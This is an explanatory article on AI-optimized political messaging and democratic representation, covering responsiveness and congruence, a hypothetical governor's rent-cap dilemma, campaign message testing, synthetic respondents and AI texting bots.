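# AI-optimized political messaging and democratic representation

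## What it means for an official to respond to voters

AI-optimized political messaging is the use of artificial intelligence to write political messages, predict how voters will react to them, and pick the versions that work best before the public sees any. Both campaigns and sitting officials do this. Most of the tools rely on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to generate new text. These models can also answer survey questions as a given kind of voter might. Like the polling and advertising research it grew out of, the practice raises the old question of whether knowing more about voters leads officials to do what voters want or helps them appear to do so while pursuing something else.

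"Responding to voters" can refer to what an official says, how the official votes, or what becomes law.

### How elections tie officials to voters

In a representative democracy, voters mostly choose officials, who then choose policies. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes point out in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* that the basic arrangements have barely changed in two centuries. Citizens choose their rulers in periodic elections. Between elections, they can criticize and make demands, but they cannot give legally binding instructions. For example, a governor who promises to lower taxes can legally raise them instead.

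In *Elections and Representation* (2012), the same three political scientists describe two mechanisms that could lead an official with that much freedom to do what voters want. On the "mandate" view, candidates propose policies, voters pick the set they prefer, and the winner carries it out. On the "accountability" view, voters judge results at the next election, so officials choose policies they expect voters to judge favorably. James Madison relied on the second mechanism in *Federalist 57* (February 1788). He argued that frequent elections would give members of the House of Representatives "an habitual recollection of their dependence on the people", since each member would have to anticipate the day when voters reviewed their use of power.

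Elections only loosely tie what politicians do to what voters want. Politicians have their own aims, and they know and do things that voters cannot see or can check only with effort. Each vote also combines judgments on taxes, schools, crime and the candidate's character into a single choice. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), call the signals that voters send "coarse" because a few issues decide campaigns and the winner works out the rest.

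Officials have to guess at voters' views between elections. Those who take their mandate seriously need to know what voters want on matters the campaign never touched, and those who mainly fear the next election need to forecast how voters will judge a decision two or three years later. Letters, protests and conversations with constituents help, but people who write letters differ from people who don't. Polls fill some of the gap by questioning a sample that resembles the electorate. Even an official who only wanted to please voters would need something like them.

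### A governor and a rent cap

In a hypothetical state, 62% of voters support a bill before the legislature that would limit annual rent increases. The governor does not want the bill to become law because he or she thinks it would discourage building and worsen the housing shortage. The governor said little about rents when running for office, so the last election did not settle the issue, and the next one is two years away.

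The governor can sign the bill, or veto it and explain why. The governor can also quietly tell legislative leaders that a weaker bill would get a signature, then sign that bill and describe it in the words of the stronger one. Or the governor can campaign against the cap while the bill is still in the legislature, hoping that support falls from 62% to 45%.

An official can sign a weak version because the term "rent cap" covers both strict and loose limits. In November 2026, voters in Elizabeth, New Jersey, limited annual increases to 3% or $20 a month, whichever is lower, according to Reason's *Rent control ballot initiatives won almost everywhere* (2026). The city had previously allowed 3%, so the largest increase permitted on a $2,000 apartment fell from $60 a month to $20. Two California cities voted on caps of 60% of inflation or 5%, which under state law could not cover single-family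 homes or buildings constructed after 1995. In Massachusetts, the highest court kept a statewide measure off the ballot. The measure would have limited increases to 5% or inflation, whichever was lower (Smith, *Mass. Supreme Judicial Court strikes rent control question on the ballot*, 2026).

Suppose the strong bill limits rent increases to 3% a year for nearly every rental home. The weak bill limits them to 10%, exempts anything built in the last thirty years, and lets landlords charge new tenants any rent. If rents in the state are rising by about 5% a year, the weak bill will restrain very few landlords. The governor could still truthfully announce at the signing that the state now has a cap on rent increases.

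### Responsiveness, congruence and salience

Political scientists use two measures of how well officials reflect public opinion. **Responsiveness** is how much officials' positions or policies change when public opinion changes, or differ where opinion differs. **Congruence** is whether a particular policy or vote matches what the majority wants.

Matsusaka (2026) gives both a simple mathematical form. Write *A* for what a legislator does and *W* for what the constituents want, on the same scale. Congruence is then some function of the gap between them that is greatest when the gap is zero, for instance

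congruence = −|*A* − *W*|

Responsiveness is the slope *β* in a regression across many legislators,

*A* = *α* + *βW* + *e*

where *α* is a constant and *e* stands for everything else that affects the decision. If legislators ignored their constituents altogether, *β* would be zero.

Policy can respond strongly to opinion and still be further from what voters want than policy that doesn't respond at all. Imagine three states whose voters want rent increases limited to 2%, 4% and 6%. If the states enact limits of 7%, 9% and 11%, policy rises one for one with opinion, so *β* is 1, but every limit is five points higher than voters want. If all three enact 4%, *β* is zero, but one state matches its voters exactly and the others miss by only two points. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared opinion with law on 39 policies and found something like the first pattern,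 with state policy highly responsive to opinion but matching the majority only half the time.

Both measures are only as good as the opinion data behind them. In a poll, 62% of people may say they support "a rent cap," but that result doesn't show whether they have 3% or 10% in mind. A researcher who recorded only that a majority wanted a cap and that the state enacted one would count the weak bill as congruent, which is the same mistake the governor who signs it is relying on voters to make.

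The level of support also doesn't measure **salience**, which is how much voters notice and care about an issue. Suppose 62% favor the strong cap, 30% oppose it and the rest have no view. If one supporter in twenty would change their vote over it, the governor would lose at most about three points at the next election by vetoing it. If one opponent in five would do so, the governor would lose up to six by signing it. A governor who cared only about reelection would then side with the minority. That might still count as a response to voters in some sense, though not in the sense of doing what most of them favor.

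### Talk, votes and policy

The governor's weak bill is hard to classify because the governor's rhetoric doesn't match the law. Jensen and Slothuus's *Is responsible political leadership possible in high-speed democratic societies?* distinguishes policy, which is what parties do about a problem, from rhetoric, which is how they present it. Each can follow either voters' present demands or what leaders believe to be in the public's longer-term interest, which gives four combinations. Signing the strong bill and boasting of it is what Jensen and Slothuus call pandering. Signing the weak bill but presenting it as if it were the strong one is manipulation, provided the governor sincerely believes that a strict cap would do harm. Giving voters the cap they want while warning about housing supply would be window dressing. Opposing the cap and arguing the case openly is persuasion.

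The scheme is useful, but it assumes that leaders act in good faith. A governor who weakened the bill to please landlords who had donated to the campaign would give the same speech and sign the same law as one acting in good faith, and voters would have a hard time telling them apart.

Researchers have reason to measure what officials say separately from what they do. Hobolt and Klemmensen (2008), in *Government responsiveness and political competition in comparative perspective*, did so for Britain, Denmark and the United States from 1970 to 2005, using speeches to measure what executives promised and public spending to measure what they did. Hager and Hilbig, in *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?*, found that German cabinet members markedly changed what they said when they received the government's own opinion research. This is good evidence that polls affect what officials say,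 but it leaves open whether laws changed too.

An official's votes can differ from both the official's speeches and the policy that results. *Mapping the Political Discourse in the Brazilian Chamber of Deputies* (2026) notes a known divergence between legislators' speeches, which they aim at the electorate, and their votes, which often follow party discipline. A vote can also be a kind of talk, as when a state senator votes for a strict rent cap, confident that the other chamber will kill it. Even an enacted law may change little if its exemptions are wide or nobody enforces it. A claim that an official "responded to voters" is therefore clearer if it specifies whether speeches, votes or policy changed.

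The political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro use two terms to describe what happens when politicians' talk follows public opinion but policy doesn't. **Crafted talk** is the use of opinion research to choose words that win support for a policy already decided on. **Simulated responsiveness** is the appearance of following public opinion without a matching change in policy. *Politicians Don't Pander*, their study of American politics in the 1990s, treats the two as parts of one strategy, but they can occur separately. A governor who vetoes the cap and uses a poll to find the most convincing explanation is engaging in crafted talk. Nobody would think the governor had done what the majority asked, so there is no simulated responsiveness. Selling the weak bill as the strong one involves both.

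Jacobs and Shapiro also object to using the word "pandering" for doing what voters want. They find it odd that a democracy should have an insult for this, and they suspect that elites keep using it because popular influence makes them uneasy. Their point seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the governor ought to sign the strong bill. Manin and colleagues define representation as acting in the public's best interest, and they deliberately leave open whether that means the policy voters want today or the one they would approve in retrospect.

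### What a poll can do for each choice

A governor who meant to sign the strong bill could use a poll to shape the policy itself. The poll could show whether the 62% want the cap to cover new buildings, or how they feel about small landlords, and the governor could ask the legislature to revise the bill to match.

For the veto, it would be useful to know how many supporters would hold it against the governor in two years, and whether they are more persuaded by the argument that rent caps discourage construction or the argument that caps help well-off tenants as much as poor ones. The answers might lead to a more honest explanation or only a smoother one.

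For the weak bill, the governor's staff would need to research wording. They would want to learn whether "a cap on rent increases" gets as much approval as "a 3% cap on rent increases", and whether people still approve after hearing about the exemptions. If approval falls sharply, the plan is dangerous, because opponents will certainly mention the exemptions.

Changing voters' minds requires the most research, because the staff must find arguments that shift opinion. The case against the rent cap is hard to make, though perhaps not hopeless. Reason observes that supporters of rent control have the easier story to tell, while landlords need longer explanations and have an obvious stake. Yet California voters have rejected statewide rent control initiatives three times by large margins, and Reason says heavily funded campaigns by property owners can produce such results. The governor might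 also leave opinion on the cap alone and try **priming**, which means increasing the weight voters give to one issue or trait when they judge a politician, without changing their view of it. If voters go to the polls thinking about crime, vetoing the cap may lose the governor few votes.

Much the same survey could serve all four purposes, so we can't tell how the governor intends to use a poll on rents just from the fact that the governor commissioned it. Focus groups, the small moderated discussions that campaigns run alongside polls, can also serve more than one purpose. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) reports on researchers who distinguish between holding a focus group to understand what voters think and holding one to decide what a party should do, such as which message or stance to adopt.

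**Message testing** means measuring how different messages change people's views or vote intentions before choosing which to use. AI could make it much cheaper, partly by replacing some human respondents with **synthetic respondents**, language models that answer as a given kind of voter would. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* attributes the appeal of such opinion data to its speed, low cost and repeatability. Which of the governor's four choices does cheaper and better testing make more attractive?

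Cheaper message testing makes all three of the governor's options easier, so it is not obvious which one it favors. Very roughly, the governor is weighing how much of the preferred policy survives against how many votes the choice loses. Signing the strong bill protects votes but gives up the policy, while a veto keeps the policy and loses votes. The weak bill keeps most of the policy and loses votes only if enough people find out and care. Better testing could make the electoral reward for signing the strong bill more certain, by showing that the 62% who support it are firm and intend to vote on the issue. It could equally well reduce the number of votes a veto loses, or find a description of the weak bill that holds up under attack.

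Schneier and Sanders argue that voters are served badly partly because officials get so little information, and that AI could carry much more of it. Jacobs and Shapiro's work supports a more pessimistic view, that officials who already know what they want will use better research to find wording that lets them get it and still win reelection. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich, in The American Prospect's *Guise and Pols*, and the political scientists Scudder and Grillos reject the assumption that voters have ready-made wishes for officials to follow or evade. They hold, in different ways, that leadership and debate properly shape opinion, so an official who tries to change it may be doing the job well.

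## How campaigns test messages, and what AI changes

A governor who plans to veto a rent cap has to choose among several arguments, such as that caps discourage construction. Staff can guess which argument will work best, or they can run a **randomized survey experiment**, in which chance decides who sees which message, so that researchers can attribute differences in answers to the message. They use it to measure each argument's **persuasive effect**, the percentage-point difference in support between people who saw the message and comparable people who didn't.

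American campaigns were already testing messages before generative AI. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) report in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* that one company, Swayable, tested ads in 6 of 30 toss-up House races in 2018 and in 20 of 36 in 2022. They analyzed all 146 experiments on candidate ads that Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive covers 617 video ads and more than 500,000 respondents, which makes it a good baseline for judging what AI adds.

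### A message test, step by step

The campaign first writes several versions of its message. Swayable's clients uploaded videos they were considering, about four per experiment on average, and named the states whose voters they cared about.

Swayable recruited people online and randomly assigned each person to see either one of the campaign's ads or a placebo, a public service announcement on something like texting while driving. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. This fails if people quit the survey at different rates depending on what they saw, and Swayable's records of who quit were incomplete. Its engineers could rebuild the full list of participants for 22 of the studies, where about 4% of people had dropped out after assignment. The ad seemed to affect the dropout rate in only one of those studies.

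After the video, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate, how favorably they felt toward the candidate, or both. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a study of AI-written policy arguments, notes that people can think well of a message without changing their minds. Asking respondents whether they found the ad convincing, though simpler, would therefore measure something else.

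The estimated effect is the difference between the groups' averages. If opposition to the rent cap averages 35.0 on a 100-point scale in the placebo group and 36.5 among people who saw the construction argument, the argument's estimated effect is 1.5 points. Analysts usually adjust for party, age and similar traits to reduce noise, but a good deal remains. Suppose people's answers vary by about 20 points around what those traits would predict. A group of 350, roughly the size Swayable used for each ad in the 2020 congressional and state races, would then give an estimate with a standard error of about one point, close to the size of the effect the campaign is trying to measure.

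Finally, the campaign pays to run the variant with the highest estimate. This assumes that a result from, for example, August still holds in October. Hewitt and colleagues found some support for this assumption when they reanalyzed several experiments that had retested policy ads after six months. The ads that did better the first time tended to do better again.

### What the tests found before generative AI

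The average ad had a small effect, and effects varied from ad to ad by about half that average. The table gives the figures for vote choice, measured right after people watched the video. "Downballot" means races below the presidency.

| Elections | Average effect (points) | Spread of true effects (standard deviation, points) | 95% interval for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
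| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The text of the published article gives the 2018 spread as 1.5 points, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4. The spread is an estimate of how much the ads' effects differ, excluding differences due to chance. It matters more to a campaign than the average effect does, because testing ads would be pointless if they all worked equally well. The data don't quite rule that out for the 2020 downballot races, where the interval reaches down to zero.

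General rules about what persuades may not be a good substitute for testing. Research assistants coded the ads for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other features that scholars and consultants consider important. Across 39 comparisons, only "pushiness" had a consistent and statistically significant association with success. Ads that coders rated as "pushier" made viewers like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but did not reliably win more votes. Features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020.

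Political professionals are also poor at predicting which messages will persuade. For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) collected 172 written messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, including marijuana, student debt and border security. The messages came from sources such as voter guides and social media posts. The researchers measured the messages' effects in an experiment with 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). Both groups did barely better than chance. About 91% of the practitioners said they worked directly on developing messages, but neither experience nor expertise in an issue improved their predictions.

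The measured effects were noisy, with fewer than 400 observations per message, and this noise can make any forecaster look less accurate than they are. But it can't explain why the professionals failed to beat the public, since both groups were judged against the same measurements.

These results suit companies that sell testing, and four of the eight people who wrote the Swayable study declared a financial interest in the firm. But the academics among them had access to every qualifying experiment and could publish whatever they found. Broockman and colleagues also reached a compatible conclusion using different messages and a different method.

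### Where AI enters the procedure

**Writing variants.** A language model can produce a hundred versions of the construction argument in minutes. Better models don't seem to make them much more persuasive. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of research with language models, summarizes an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues on 24 models of different sizes. Larger models wrote more persuasive political messages, but the gains shrank quickly as size increased. AI probably has a larger effect on how many variants a campaign can afford.

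Whether a campaign would save more from cheaper production or cheaper testing depends on the medium. Hewitt and colleagues assume that a Senate campaign pays $15,000 to produce a video ad and $2.50 for each survey respondent. Ten ads tested on 1,500 people each would then cost $150,000 to make and $37,500 to test, so cheaper production would save far more. Cheaper respondents would save more for text messages, which were never expensive to write, because testing a hundred of them on 1,500 people each would cost $375,000.

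**Screening on synthetic respondents.** Synthetic respondents could avoid this cost. In a simple version, staff give a model a voter's profile and a message, and ask how that voter would rate the message. They repeat this over profiles that match the electorate and rank the messages by average rating. *Using AI for Political Polling* describes how the questioning could narrow to married, retirement-age men in rural Illinois who have no college degree and lost a job in the last recession. An ordinary poll would include almost nobody like that.

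The answers are still predictions. The consultant Allen Porter writes in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026) that "no voter actually gave" them, and their accuracy varies by question and group. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers parties rules for when to rely on simulated focus groups and when to bring in people. The rules depend on the purpose of the research, the risk of acting on it, and how well real data ground the simulation. In an interview with Karpas, Novelli accepted simulation for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance with another party. Novelli also warned that models reproduce average behavior well and outliers badly. A simulated message test could therefore miss the small group that a message infuriates.

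**Reading open-ended replies.** A rating can show that the construction argument failed without showing why. Staff could ask respondents to explain their answers, but then someone would have to read up to 15,000 explanations. A language model can sort them into themes, such as "builders will build anyway" or "my landlord is a corporation", and count how often each appears. Consultants already use AI for related work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), 37% named summarizing or analyzing large volumes of research, news or transcripts among AI's most valuable uses, up from 24% a year earlier.

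**Texting with voters.** Campaigns can also use AI to collect opinions outside surveys. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that text in a candidate's voice, answer questions and record what each voter wants. Campaigns then use these records to shape later messages. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the bot takes over if the voter replies. One vendor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, called this "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before."

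These exchanges happen on a large scale, but the people who answer may not be typical. Santalucia said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten texts or more. That works out to between 5 and 20 long conversations for every 1,000 voters. Like people who write letters to officials, these voters have chosen to take part, so a campaign wanting to know how tenants in general feel about the rent cap would still need a representative sample.

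Texting also lets a campaign test a message while deploying it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that AI texting bots record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds. If the software chose at random which argument to try on each voter and then asked for the voter's view, every conversation would add to an experiment. Without the random choice, the campaign would learn only which arguments came up in conversations that went well.

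### What picking the best message is worth

Is it better to test a few messages on people or screen a great many on a model? A simple formula gives a rough answer. Suppose the true effects of *k* messages follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The campaign can't see the true effects, only a score for each message, and the correlation between scores and true effects is *r*. If the campaign runs the message with the highest score, its expected gain over a message picked at random is about

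gain = *r* × *s* × *E*(*k*)

where *E*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. The reasoning is that the best of *k* scores lies, on average, *E*(*k*) standard deviations above the mean score. Because scores are imperfect, the true effect of that message will on average be only *r* times as far above the mean, and each standard deviation of true effects is worth *s* points.

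*E*(*k*) grows slowly, from about 1.54 for ten messages to 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The results below use an *s* of 0.5 points, the estimate for downballot races in 2020.

| How the campaign chooses | Assumed *r* | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant picks from 10 messages by instinct | near 0 | near 0 |
| Test 10 messages on real respondents | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| Screen 100 AI-written messages on synthetic respondents | 0.3 | 0.38 |
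| Screen 1,000 AI-written messages the same way | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Screen 100, then test the best 10 on real respondents | 0.3, then about 0.7 | 0.77 |

The values of *r* are illustrative assumptions. Under them, a careful test of ten messages beats a rough screen of a hundred, or even a thousand. The screen of a hundred would do better only if its *r* were above about 0.43. Doing both is better than doing either alone, provided that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the chance errors in the survey. This suggests synthetic respondents may be more useful as a first filter than as a replacement for people.

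An *r* of 0.7 is rather generous to human testing. If answers vary by 20 points, as supposed earlier, reaching it takes about 1,500 respondents per message. With 350, *r* falls to about 0.42 and the gain from testing ten messages falls to 0.33 points, slightly less than the gain from the screen. The calculation may also be too generous to AI, because it assumes that AI-written messages differ from one another as much as Swayable's ads did. A hundred paraphrases from one model might differ less, and halving *s* would halve the gain.

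Even in a good test, the winning message looks better than it is, because the top score usually reflects both a strong message and good luck. When *r* is 0.7, luck accounts for about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average message.

All these gains are also far larger than a campaign would see in an election. People in a survey watch the whole ad and answer immediately, whereas voters may half-watch it and have weeks to forget it. According to the errata, effects in surveys are about 100 times those in the field. At that ratio, a gain of 0.54 points becomes about 0.005 points, or roughly 50 people per million.

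Campaigns still have reason to care, because the relative gain may persist. An extra 0.54 points on an average of 1.2 is a 45% improvement. If all effects shrink in the same proportion, the same advertising budget wins 45% more votes. Hewitt and colleagues also assume proportional shrinkage, but they point out that nobody has tested this assumption and that it would be wrong if some ads wore off faster than others.

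They start from an earlier estimate that television advertising wins one net vote for every $200. At that rate, a campaign with a $1 million media budget would gain about 5,000 votes without testing, and one with $5 million would gain 25,000. In their simulations, testing adds about 1,600 votes for the first campaign and 15,200 for the second. The richer campaign has five times the money but gains more than nine times as many votes from testing, because it can afford to test more and then shows the winning ad to more people. They calculate that campaigns should spend roughly 10% to 13% of their media budgets on tests.

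AI could weaken one half of this argument, because if it makes ads and first-round screening cheap, poorer campaigns can afford them too. They still couldn't afford to show the winning ad to as many people, so richer campaigns would keep some of their advantage. So far, larger consulting firms have been more likely to pay for the more advanced tools. In the AAPC survey, 61% of consultants at firms with more than 25 employees said that their firm paid for enterprise or custom AI tools, compared with 14% at firms with five or fewer.

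### How widely campaigns use AI

Most American political consultants now use AI regularly. In the AAPC's March 2026 survey, 57% said they used it daily for work, up from 34% in 2025, and 83% used it at least weekly. More Republicans (64%) than Democrats (49%) used it daily. Members mostly valued it for internal work such as drafting proposals (38%) and brainstorming about message or strategy (34%). Fewer mentioned writing copy or ad scripts.

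A smaller survey of 68 campaign professionals found more use of AI for writing. Greenwood (2026), in *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, reports that 59% used AI to draft copy and 53% to generate ad creative, but only 23% used it to target voters. Four newsletter writers and consultants ran the survey online, so it may overrepresent people interested in the subject.

Spending records also show this growth, but they are less complete. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) excerpts a Washington Post analysis of campaign finance reports. The analysis found that 39 congressional candidates and about 30 political committees and parties had disclosed payments to OpenAI. The largest political customer, the Republican National Committee, had paid only about $9,700. Consultants told the Post that the reports understate how many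 candidates use AI to craft messages, partly because voters trust a message less when they know a machine wrote it.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 finished ads made at least partly with AI in the 2026 election cycle. Advertisers spent at least $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 that the project identified in 2024 (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). The project considers its count too low because AI use is often hard to detect.

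None of these figures measures how many campaigns test messages with AI. The AAPC came closest when it asked whether it was ethical for a campaign to use machine learning, trained on past campaign data, to find the ads that persuade best or raise the most money. Of those who responded, 80% said yes, but the AAPC didn't ask who was doing it. The Swayable results give some reason to doubt how well this method works, because what persuaded voters in one election often didn't persuade them in the next.

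### Testing a policy and testing its wording

Whether the governor can learn what voters want from a test depends on what differs between the messages. Suppose the staff randomly split respondents into three groups and ask each group whether it would support a bill. The percentages below are invented.

| Description | Bill it fits | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "A cap on rent increases" | either | 62% |
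| "A 3% cap covering nearly every rental home" | strong | 60% |
| "A 10% cap that exempts new tenants and homes built in the last thirty years" | weak | 38% |

The second and third descriptions differ in policy, and comparing them shows that voters prefer the strong bill by 22 points. That result can help a governor decide which bill to sign. The first and third can both describe the weak bill, and comparing them shows that leaving out the details gains 24 points, which is useful once the governor has decided. Tests that vary only the wording hold the policy fixed, so repeating them would not show the governor that voters prefer the strong bill.

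Testing positions properly is harder than it looks in the table, because every position has to be put into words. If the description of the weak bill is clumsier, part of the 22 points is due to the writing. One remedy is to describe each bill in many ways and compare the averages. AI makes that much easier, so it could improve tests of policy as well as tests of wording.

The Swayable archive offers little help with the governor's first question because it consists of ads for or against candidates. Hewitt and colleagues left out ads that aimed to persuade viewers about issues. The archive's results still fed an argument among Democrats about "popularism", the view that candidates should emphasize positions that poll well and keep quiet about the others. The journalist Ben Smith (2023), in *New study shoots down popular Democratic theories*, quotes a presentation in which Swayable's chief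 executive concluded that the choice of issue did not reliably predict which ads persuaded voters. The writer Matthew Yglesias, a leading popularist, replied that it is easier for a company to sell a "miracle solution" than to tell candidates to say and do what is popular.

Yglesias had not seen the study, but the reply is somewhat persuasive. An ad about health care and an ad about crime can work equally well for the same candidate, but that doesn't show that voters would be equally happy with any health care policy. Testing that would require varying the candidate's position on health care.

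OpenAI's rules for campaigns partly follow the same line. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, complained to the Post that it makes no sense to let a campaign use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy. Treating the two differently has some logic, although a campaign can draft a policy with a chatbot without asking voters about it. Enforcement has also been uneven. In the Post's tests that summer, ChatGPT wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers, then refused the same request some weeks later.

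Conversations by text could serve either purpose. If hundreds of tenants tell a bot about 8% rent increases in new buildings, the governor could fix the problem in the bill or only mention it sympathetically at the signing. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that the campaign had adopted AI texting to help make sure that "people feel seen and listened to". Hewitt and colleagues briefly suggest that politicians might similarly use experiments to learn how to "explain" their positions, but leave the consequences for representation to future research.

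## The case that testing makes officials more responsive

A governor who believes that only 45% of voters support a strict rent cap may veto it, expecting voters to approve. If support is really 62%, an accurate poll could persuade the governor to sign the bill. Optimists about AI in politics think many of the gaps between policy and public opinion are mistakes of this kind, which cheaper opinion research would correct.

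### Why better information should move policy

The argument starts from officials' wish to keep their jobs. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien cite research suggesting that politicians grew more reliably interested in pleasing voters as politics became a career in the twentieth century. They also cite the political scientist John Geer's argument that polling made it easier to learn what the public wants.

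Politicians seem to need help understanding what their constituents think. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that American politicians tended to overestimate how conservative their constituents were, and researchers have since found a similar bias in several other countries.

One likely reason is that officials hear from an unusual set of people. In *The Citizen as Respondent*, Verba (1996) compared recipients of Social Security with recipients of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then a cash welfare program for poor families. The welfare recipients were more than twice as likely to report serious trouble meeting basic needs for food, housing or health. Yet three times as many Social Security recipients had been politically active about their own program. An official who relied on letters and meetings would hear mostly from the group with less need.

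Pollsters seek out people who otherwise stay silent. Verba also answered the complaint that polls turn leaders into followers. He argued that without polls, such leaders would still follow opinion, but it would come "more likely from the better parts of town". A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, AAPOR (2013), similarly concluded that leaders' use of opinion data can be good for democracy, though pollsters have an interest in saying so.

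### Information for small offices

Presidents can commission polls whenever they like, but a state legislator may have almost no data on the district. Suppose a state has 100 districts and a newspaper polls 1,000 people about the rent cap. That gives each legislator about ten respondents. A sensible legislator would treat so small a sample with suspicion and estimate the district's support as

estimate = *S* + *ρ*(*D* − *S*)

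where *S* is support in the whole state, *D* is support among the district's own respondents, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in *D* that reflects real differences between districts rather than chance. If true support varies across districts with a standard deviation of 6 points, *ρ* is about 0.13 with ten respondents and about 0.86 with 400. When the district's sample comes out 20 points below the state average, the legislator with ten respondents should conclude that the district is only about 3 points below it. The legislator with 400 should conclude that it is about 17 points below.

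If every legislator then followed the estimate exactly, responsiveness across districts (the slope *β* defined earlier) would equal *ρ*. Better data alone would raise it from 0.13 to 0.86. This is a best case because it assumes legislators are already completely willing to follow voters, but it shows how much poor information could matter.

AI might supply the missing data by interviewing people cheaply, sorting their answers, or estimating local opinion from other sources. Some local data already exist. Bloomberg Center for Cities' *Improving Voter-Centered Representation in Local Government* describes TrueViews, a resource from Harvard Law School's Election Law Clinic that gives city leaders detailed figures on public opinion. Candidates at a disadvantage are also trying AI texting. Ace Parsi, the West Virginia Democrat, uses it despite being "personally pretty against AI," as Parsi told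 CBS News. The software can exchange texts with far more voters than a campaign's staff and volunteers can reach.

### Schneier and Sanders on what elections leave out

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, make the broadest version of the argument. Their book *Rewiring Democracy* treats democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions. On this view, elections carry little information about what voters want. A choice between two candidates conveys at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, so a voter with independent views on twenty such questions would need twenty bits to express them.

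Ballot measures let voters express a little more of what they want, but Schneier and Sanders write in AI Frontiers that a popular idea can fail because of a small flaw in its wording, and its supporters may then wait years for another try. They imagine an AI "proxy" that learns a person's political preferences, predicts the person's answer to a new question, and asks the person when it is unsure. Voters could then respond to many options instead of accepting or rejecting one bill. On rent caps, for example, they could give their views on the size of the cap, new buildings and small landlords. Schneier and Sanders concede that this involves "an awful lot of 'ifs' and 'coulds'", including whether the company that builds the proxy biases it.

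Proponents' nearest existing example is Anno Takahiro's 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, describe how an AI avatar answered 8,600 questions during a seventeen-day livestream. Anno also revised the campaign's manifesto using hundreds of comments, and finished fifth among 56 candidates. Anno later won a seat in the upper house of the national legislature as the founder of a new party, Team Mirai. The party won 11 seats in the 2026 lower-house election, according to 조 (2026), in *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, an interview with Anno for HuffPost Korea.

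The manifesto matters more to the argument than the avatar because public comments changed the candidate's positions, not only the campaign's wording. But this is a single case, the commenters were self-selected, and the change was to a manifesto rather than to law.

In *Rewiring Democracy*, a 2026 review of the book, Diab objects that democratic institutions do more than process information. They also give people a place to disagree, compromise and deal with one another as equals. Knowing exactly what every tenant and landlord wants would not tell the governor how to weigh one against the other. Schneier accepts some of this. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, a talk in which he calls elections "informationally poor", he warns that collecting preferences more efficiently "might not be better, even if it is more accurate", since people also need to take part. These objections limit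 what information can achieve, but they don't give officials a reason to guess what people want when they could find out.

### Rymon on representatives who must explain themselves

Information about what the public wants might also make it harder for officials to plead ignorance. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a literature review by a master's student at Tel Aviv University, considers online platforms where very large numbers of people could debate policy while AI summarizes their views. Representatives now have some freedom because the public's wishes are vague and someone has to interpret them. Rymon suggests that they would lose part of that freedom if a platform displayed detailed preferences in real time. They might have to justify openly any departure from clear public demands, and more of their work would be reconciling those demands with practical constraints.

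Suppose everyone could see that 60% of voters wanted a 3% cap on rent increases covering nearly every rental home. The governor could still sign a bill with a 10% cap, but would have trouble claiming that voters had asked for it. To defend the bill honestly, the governor would have to explain why the 3% cap was unworkable, perhaps by citing a forecast that construction would fall by a third under it, and opponents could then check the forecast.

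Rymon suggests this as a possibility but has no data showing that it happens. It also depends on the results being public, and campaigns usually keep their research private. Vendors of AI texting told NPR that their clients were reluctant to discuss it publicly, partly to protect what one vendor called their "secret sauce". Voters can't use private results to hold an official to account, although the official can still use them to correct mistakes.

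### Listening as a product

People who sell the tools make bolder claims. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion lets campaigns run their own chatbots, told NPR that its goal was to "put the microphone back in the hand of the voter". Andrew Missey, who builds similar tools, argues in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) that campaigns could always send 100,000 messages, but only AI lets them answer the 20,000 replies. Robert Tatterson's company, Amygdala, sells "Voter Digital Twins", AI replicas of voters. In Campaigns & Elections' *Embrace AI*, Tatterson says such tools help campaigns address the issues voters care about.

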